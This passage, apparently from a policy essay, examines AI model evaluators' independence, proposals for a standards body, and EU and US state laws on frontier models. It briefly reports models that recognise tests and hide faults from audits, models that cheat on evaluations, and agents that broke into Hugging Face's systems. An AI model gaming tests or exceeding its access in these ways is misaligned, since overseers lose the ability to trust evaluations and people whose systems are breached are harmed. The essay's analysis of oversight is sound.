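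The United States responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars a firm that audits a listed company from selling it most kinds of consulting. Independent members of the company's board choose the auditor, rather than the managers whose figures it will check. The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to someone else after five years. If a senior auditor becomes the company's head of finance, the firm must usually wait a year before auditing that company again. A separate public body inspects the auditors' work and can punish them.

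AI evaluators have few equivalents of the safeguards on financial auditors. A rule against selling other services would probably prevent Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while promoting Anthropic's products. OpenAI's new protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them. No public body inspects evaluators' work. Accountants can compare a company's books with detailed accounting standards, whereas evaluators haven't agreed on how to score a model that cheats.

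An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. Factories there had to commission audits of their pollution, and normally chose and paid the auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three co-authors randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish how much the central fund contributed. Repeating measurements would also be harder in AI audits, since a second team would need the same access to the model.

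### Proposals for a standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a central body for AI based on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by the brokers and supervised by the government. Under the proposal, as described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would pay for the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Companies would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models might have to pass them before being sold in the United States. Start-ups and universities would be exempt.

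Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 recommends and five times what SecureBio had for Astra. Companies could also no longer choose a friendly tester or drop a critical one. But they would still pay collectively and have representatives on the board. Such a body could be independent of each company and still favor the industry, for example by setting requirements that suit existing companies. Hassabis also wanted it to cover Chinese models but did not explain how it would get Chinese companies to submit them.

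The three chief executives disagree about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with immediate power to block a release. Altman prefers an international forum led by the United States, which would certify companies and countries and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Hassabis told Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped the watchdog he proposed would be working before the end of the year. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing it in September.

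Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She also wanted standards of measurement, ways to tell the people affected about failed tests, and an obligation to correct the faults. A standards body could provide the first two without new power over releases. The obligation would need enforcement, by law or through an agreement that companies couldn't easily leave.

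### When an honest test gives false reassurance

A passed test is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous model would have failed it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and an audit catches 60% of these without raising any false alarms. It passes 40 faulty models along with the 900 sound ones, so a model that passes has about a 4% chance of being faulty. Now suppose models get better at recognising tests, and the same audit catches only 10% of the faults. It then passes 90 faulty models, and a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being faulty, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before the audit.

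The auditors may have been equally careful in both cases, and their reports on the models that passed would look the same. The reassurance becomes false when the company or the public still assumes that the audit catches 60%. Developers could update the estimate by regularly planting faults in some models and giving them to auditors who don't know which ones are faulty, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

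A result can also be correct about one model and mislead people about another. Evaluators may have tested a version that the company later trained further, or used weaker tools than its customers have. The restrictions on publication make this more likely. According to thezvi, Transluce is not allowed to publish what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A favourable public report would therefore leave readers uninformed about those models, which are the most likely to cause harm before release. Apollo's chief executive now expects the danger to arise at that stage.

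## Whether evaluation work has led to binding rules

Evaluators would depend less on the goodwill of AI companies if the law gave them access to models and required companies to act on their findings. The European Union and three US states now have laws on the most advanced models, so we can check what these laws require and how much of it came from evaluators.

### Four duties a law can impose

A law can require a developer to test its models, publish the results, give an outside auditor access, or stop or change course after a bad result. Only the last of these directly restrains a company. A company could meet any of the other three requirements without changing its plans. It could test a model thoroughly and tell nobody, publish alarming results and still release the model, or give an auditor every document and ignore the report. These requirements still matter, because nobody can enforce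 a duty to stop without knowing the results.

In this table, SB and AB stand for Senate Bill and Assembly Bill:

| Rule | Test | Publish | Admit an outside auditor | Stop or change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | Mostly reports to regulators | If the European Commission orders an evaluation | If the Commission requires it |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Summaries, where necessary | Usually | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
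| California SB 53 | By the company's own methods | Yes | No | Only if the company's framework promises it |
| New York RAISE Act | By the company's own methods | Yes | No | Only if the company's framework promises it |
| Illinois SB 315 | By the company's own methods | Yes | Yes, every year | Only if the company's framework promises it |
| California SB 813 | No | No | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | No | No, but auditors must register | No |
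| White House accord | Promised | No | Promised | Companies promise to fix problems |

The EU has gone furthest in making evaluation mandatory. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, try to provoke them into misbehaving, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Companies may sign a more detailed code of practice to show that they comply. A signatory normally has to bring in independent evaluators, and may go ahead with a model only if the company judges the risks acceptable by criteria it writes itself. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The EU's rules come closest to meeting Alfour's demand that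 the law forbid dangerous models, although the Commission has to find the danger before it can act against a model.

California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same law, according to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, from MultiState's newsletter on state legislation. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a company promises in its framework to hold back any model above some threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law, but the law adds no restraint if the company makes no such promise. California's SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. This makes the crudest kind of safety-washing illegal, but a company may still use an easy test and report it honestly.

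These laws also cover internal deployment, which voluntary tests have often missed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but the public has no right to see them. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois, where developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

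Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. The audit covers the kind of work that evaluators already do, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on what the auditor may see and what happens to the results. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with earlier laws that relied on companies' own documents and reports.

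California's two newer laws concern auditors rather than developers. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide which auditors are competent enough to qualify as "independent verification organizations" (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). These auditors may take payment from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and the law explicitly says that no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 will create a public register and bar unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state law (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). California will therefore regulate auditors without requiring any AI developer to hire one, whereas Illinois requires developers to hire auditors. A company could presumably use a California-approved auditor to satisfy the Illinois requirement, which would make California's laws more useful than they look.

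The White House Accord on Super Intelligence imposes no legal duties. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Under its four layers, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models in training and in use, have an internal team check the monitoring, let an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. It also sets no threshold above which a company would hold back a model.

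The dates and penalties vary as much as the duties:

| Rule | When it applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Published 10 July 2025 | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
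| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Civil fines, with a separate amount for later violations |
| California SB 813 | From 1 January 2027, criteria for auditors due by 2028 | None for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Register due by 1 January 2029 | Auditors can lose their registration |
| White House accord | Since 29 September 2026 | None |

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a European fine of $600 million. California's largest fine for a single violation equals about 26 minutes of that company's revenue. The Californian law still has some value, since a company may care more about a public finding that it broke its word than about the fine, and one failure could involve several violations. But a fine of that size is unlikely to decide whether a company releases a valuable model.

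### What the laws took from evaluators and companies

The duty to have a framework is the clearest case of evaluation work influencing binding rules. In 2023 METR described how a company could write one, and Anthropic adopted the first with METR's advice, soon followed by OpenAI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds, and SB 53 later turned a version of this promise into law. It requires a large developer to explain, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must also publish a transparency report, similar to a system card, with a new model. The EU's code of practice requires a document similar to the framework.

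METR apparently did not plan this. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, Alfour quotes METR as describing these policies as a first step for worried companies to take themselves, not something designed for policymakers. He offers the quote as a criticism, but it also suggests that evaluators can influence a law without lobbying for it, because legislators borrow what already exists.

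Test results played a part in California too. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than any of the state laws in the table. He said that regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and how they are changing, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's final report, in June 2025, cited companies' own evaluations as evidence that the dangers from weapons and loss of control had grown, even in the three months since its draft. It recommended transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. SB 53 adopted the first three that September. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney attributes his bill, SB 813, to the recommendation for third-party assessment.

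Defenders of evaluations can therefore say that a governor asked for evidence, evaluators had some, and a law followed. A critic can answer that Newsom used the lack of evidence as a reason to veto SB 1047 in 2024, that the promise of better measurements gave him a way to put off regulation, and that the later law was weaker. Both accounts fit the dates, and which is right depends on whether he would have signed SB 1047 if nobody had been offering to measure anything. This seems doubtful, since several large AI companies and many investors opposed the bill.

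Evaluators' part in the drafting is harder to trace. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped set up the UK institute, was one of the vice-chairs in charge of writing the EU's code of practice. *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. The reader who listed existing laws in reply to Alfour also claimed that evaluators had often been "quite instrumental" in getting them passed, but added "as far as I'm aware" and did not say what any evaluator had done.

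Some provisions would probably exist without evaluation work. Aviation has long had incident reporting, and finance has rules to protect whistleblowers. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented both as main features of SB 53. If nobody had invented capability thresholds, legislators might have copied more from these older industries, or made developers legally responsible for harm and let them choose how to prevent it. The evidence that evaluators shaped the form of the laws is stronger than the evidence that they caused the laws to pass.

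### Incidents, public pressure and companies' support

The break-ins of 2026 can't have prompted the three state framework laws, including the audits in Illinois's law, because legislators had finished work on all three before the break-ins happened. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May, although the governor didn't sign it until 6 July.

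SB 813 is a mixed case. When Newsom signed it on 9 September, its author, Jerry McNerney, said that people had learned "just this week" that AI systems with agents threatened humanity. But he had introduced the proposal in 2025, and a Senate committee had approved a version of it that April by 10 votes to none. The September news may have helped the bill through its final step, or it may only have been useful for publicity.

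The incidents' influence is clearest in the accord. Its signatories promise to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also connects the accord with the incidents. So the industry's largest accidents to that point led the American president to accept promises from the companies, and he remarked that it might later "make sense" to put them into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a legal definition within 60 days. A definition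 could be useful in a future law, but it places no obligations on companies.

This is discouraging for Kulveit's hope that visible accidents would lead to serious action, at least in Washington and in the first few months.

In at least one case, a commercial developer's internal evaluation probably helped prompt a federal executive order, but the order's model reviews are voluntary. About two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at hacking to release, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and computer security. The order, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to strengthen their own defences and lets developers submit powerful models for government examination before release. Hatheway had written in May that the plan for such reviews might mean public concern had finally reached officials. That concern is hard to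 separate from Anthropic's tests, because the public heard about Mythos from Anthropic.

Companies supported several of these measures. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI has endorsed using the three states' shared template as the basis of a national standard, a route it calls "reverse federalism". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. Such support makes a law easier to pass, but it also suggests that the law will require little new work from these companies. A company that already publishes a framework and system cards has most of the required documents, while a rival that publishes nothing has to produce them. OpenAI's endorsement would be stronger evidence that it was willing to give something up if the states had required something it was not already doing.

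### How bills lost their strongest parts

Companies and governors removed more from these bills than evaluators appear to have. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to limit what the state could do before any harm occurred. After they made some of the changes it wanted, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

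New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonable risk in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed with legislators to change it, and much of the final text came from SB 53, which has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90% from $10 million and $30 million. The heaviest duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a well-funded company could escape them if it trains a very capable model before it has many customers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original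 bill used the computing power and money that went into the model instead, which are a better guide to danger than revenue.

The June executive order was also scaled back. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release, but the signed order asks for 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who says Trump put off signing the stricter draft after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. The government has kept the details of its review framework confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish them.

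SB 813 changed more than any of the other bills, and its history, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), is the best example for critics of evaluations. The first version let private organisations certify AI models, and a developer sued over damage caused by a certified model could have defeated the claim by producing the certificate. A later draft only had the court presume that the developer had been careful, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the law that Newsom signed, a court may consider an audit but need not accept it as proof.

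If the first version had passed, a system of outside tests would have weakened an existing legal restraint on developers. This would have been close to what Alfour fears, and the proposal came from an organisation that promotes verification. A weak certificate would have been worse than none, because it would have given developers legal protection. Legislators removed that protection, but they also removed most of the bill's force. In mid-2026 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was still considering a version with a state commission that would write safety standards. The version put to the final vote on 30 August had no commission, even though the break-in at Hugging Face had been public for six weeks by then.

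One draft of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law dropped both rules. It forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only during the audit, and otherwise relies on a general rule against interests that would impair their independence. The bill had no formal opponents in 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*, though a software trade group wrote that audits were expensive and the field was still immature. A waiting period might have excluded many of the few people able to do the work, but without one, auditors could hope for a job with the company soon after the audit.

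### Whether evaluations took effort from stronger laws

Alfour claims that evaluations crowd out work on binding rules, and that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to side with companies against them. His essay names no bill that an evaluator opposed. In at least one case on the other side, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the strongest of these bills. Dan Hendrycks, who led the centre, had helped write the study of safety benchmarks and co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Opponents accused him of promoting a law that would bring his company customers by requiring tests, and he gave up his shares. That incentive would lead evaluators to support binding rules, whereas Alfour worries about an incentive to oppose them.

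The sums are large enough for the complaint to matter. The $71 million that donors pledged to METR is more than three times the $20 million that Anthropic gave in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political organisation backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. If METR's donors had given their money to campaigners for regulation instead, they could have matched much of what Leading the Future raised.

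But money doesn't move so easily between the two kinds of work. American charities like METR can spend only a limited amount on lobbying, at most $1 million a year under the test that many of them choose. To fund more than that, donors would have had to give to a different sort of organisation, usually without a tax deduction. Informing the public and officials about a danger often doesn't count as lobbying, so Alfour could reply that charities have more room for the work he favours than this limit suggests. Staff face limits too, because civil servants at the UK institute can't campaign for a law at all. Measuring the diversion properly would require asking donors what they would otherwise have funded, preferably before telling them the purpose of the question.

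A comparison of governments gives Alfour's claim some support. Britain has the best-known testing institute but no special law on advanced models. The American federal government has no such law either, and its institute, CAISI, has only voluntary testing agreements with five companies. California, New York and Illinois passed laws without having an institute. Having an institute may make a government feel that it has dealt with the problem. Or governments that don't want to regulate may set up institutes because they are cheap and offend nobody, in which case closing the institutes would not produce laws. The EU has both a law and an office that can order tests, so the two can coexist. There are too few governments to compare to establish which explanation is right.

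The displacement could also happen inside a single bill. A duty to publish may take the place of a duty to stop because legislators' time and companies' patience are limited. This appears to have happened in New York, where California's text replaced much of the original bill. Company frameworks made the weaker option available. But Hochul could still have signed the stronger bill, and without frameworks to refer to, she might have vetoed it, as Newsom did with SB 1047.

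### Rules built on company practice

When a law holds companies to frameworks they wrote themselves, a company can weaken the standard it has to meet. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months. The law permits such changes as long as the company publishes the new version with its reasons. A state official who later checked Anthropic's compliance would compare its behaviour with the new policy. Illinois auditors will have the same problem from 2028 and may have to report full compliance with a framework they consider far too weak.

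Companies also influence what others in the industry consider normal. If three developers set similar thresholds for biological weapons, a fourth can point to theirs, and a legislator who wants a lower one has to explain why the whole industry is wrong. The largest companies can afford the lawyers and safety staff that such a system needs. Smaller developers are mostly exempt from the full duties for now, but investors know that these companies will lose the exemption as they grow.

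The main defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows the right thresholds, so a legislature that fixed them in 2025 would have got some wrong. A test that seemed demanding when legislators chose it could have become useless before the law took effect. It may be better to make companies state their own standards and keep to them, then tighten the duties as knowledge improves. The laws leave some room for tightening. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, and New York's financial regulator can write more detailed rules. Illinois was able to add audits only nine months after California's first law, partly because a framework gives auditors something definite to check.

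So far, copying SB 53 has weakened the New York law and given Illinois a base for a stronger one. Whether states can keep building on SB 53 may depend on Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 already stops towns and counties from making their own AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered an effort against state regulation, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a federal policy that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Congress could adopt the shared template as a minimum, which would let states keep adding to it, or as a maximum, which would prevent them from requiring more than companies' 2023 practices.

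### An illustrative break-even calculation

People who accept that evaluations both speed up AI and help to produce laws still have to compare the two. The figures here are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose the work brings dangerous systems one month closer, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Effective rules would cut that risk by 2 points. If the work raises the chance of getting such rules by some amount, its expected benefit is that amount multiplied by 2 points. It breaks even when

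rise in the chance of rules = months lost × cost per month ÷ cut in risk from the rules.

This gives 1 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05. The work must raise the chance of effective rules by more than 5 percentage points, say from 20% to over 25%, to be worth its cost. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Number changed | Favourable value | Rise needed | Unfavourable value | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
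| Months lost | 0.5 | 2.5 points | 3 | 15 points |
| Cost per month | 0.02 points | 1 point | 0.5 points | 25 points |
| Cut in risk from the rules | 5 points | 2 points | 0.05 points | 200 points |

Doubling the months, doubling the harm per month and halving the benefit of the rules all have the same effect, so no number matters more in the formula, but some are more uncertain than others. It is hard to believe that audits and benchmarks have brought dangerous AI closer by several years. Under Christiano's estimates, the harm per month could even be negative if faster progress now slowed later progress enough, and then the work would be justified even if it led to no rules. But the benefit of the rules seems most uncertain, because "rules" can mean anything from a power to withdraw a model to a duty to post a document on a website.

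The last entry in the table is impossible because a probability cannot rise by 200 points. If a law cuts the risk by less than 0.1 points and the other numbers stay the same, even work that took the law from impossible to certain would not make up for the lost month. A critic who thinks the state laws are mostly paperwork can therefore accept every claim about evaluators' influence on them and still think the trade is a bad one. Defenders have to argue either that losing the month does very little harm or that these laws will lead to stronger ones.

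The calculation can also include the complaint about displacement. Suppose a modest law would reduce risk by 0.5 points and a strong law by 2 points, and evaluation work makes the modest law 30 percentage points more likely but the strong law 5 percentage points less likely. The first effect reduces risk by 0.15 points and the second adds 0.10, for a net reduction of 0.05. Counting the lost month, which adds 0.1 points, turns this into a net increase of 0.05. If the work made the strong law only 2 percentage points less likely, it would reduce risk by 0.01 points overall.
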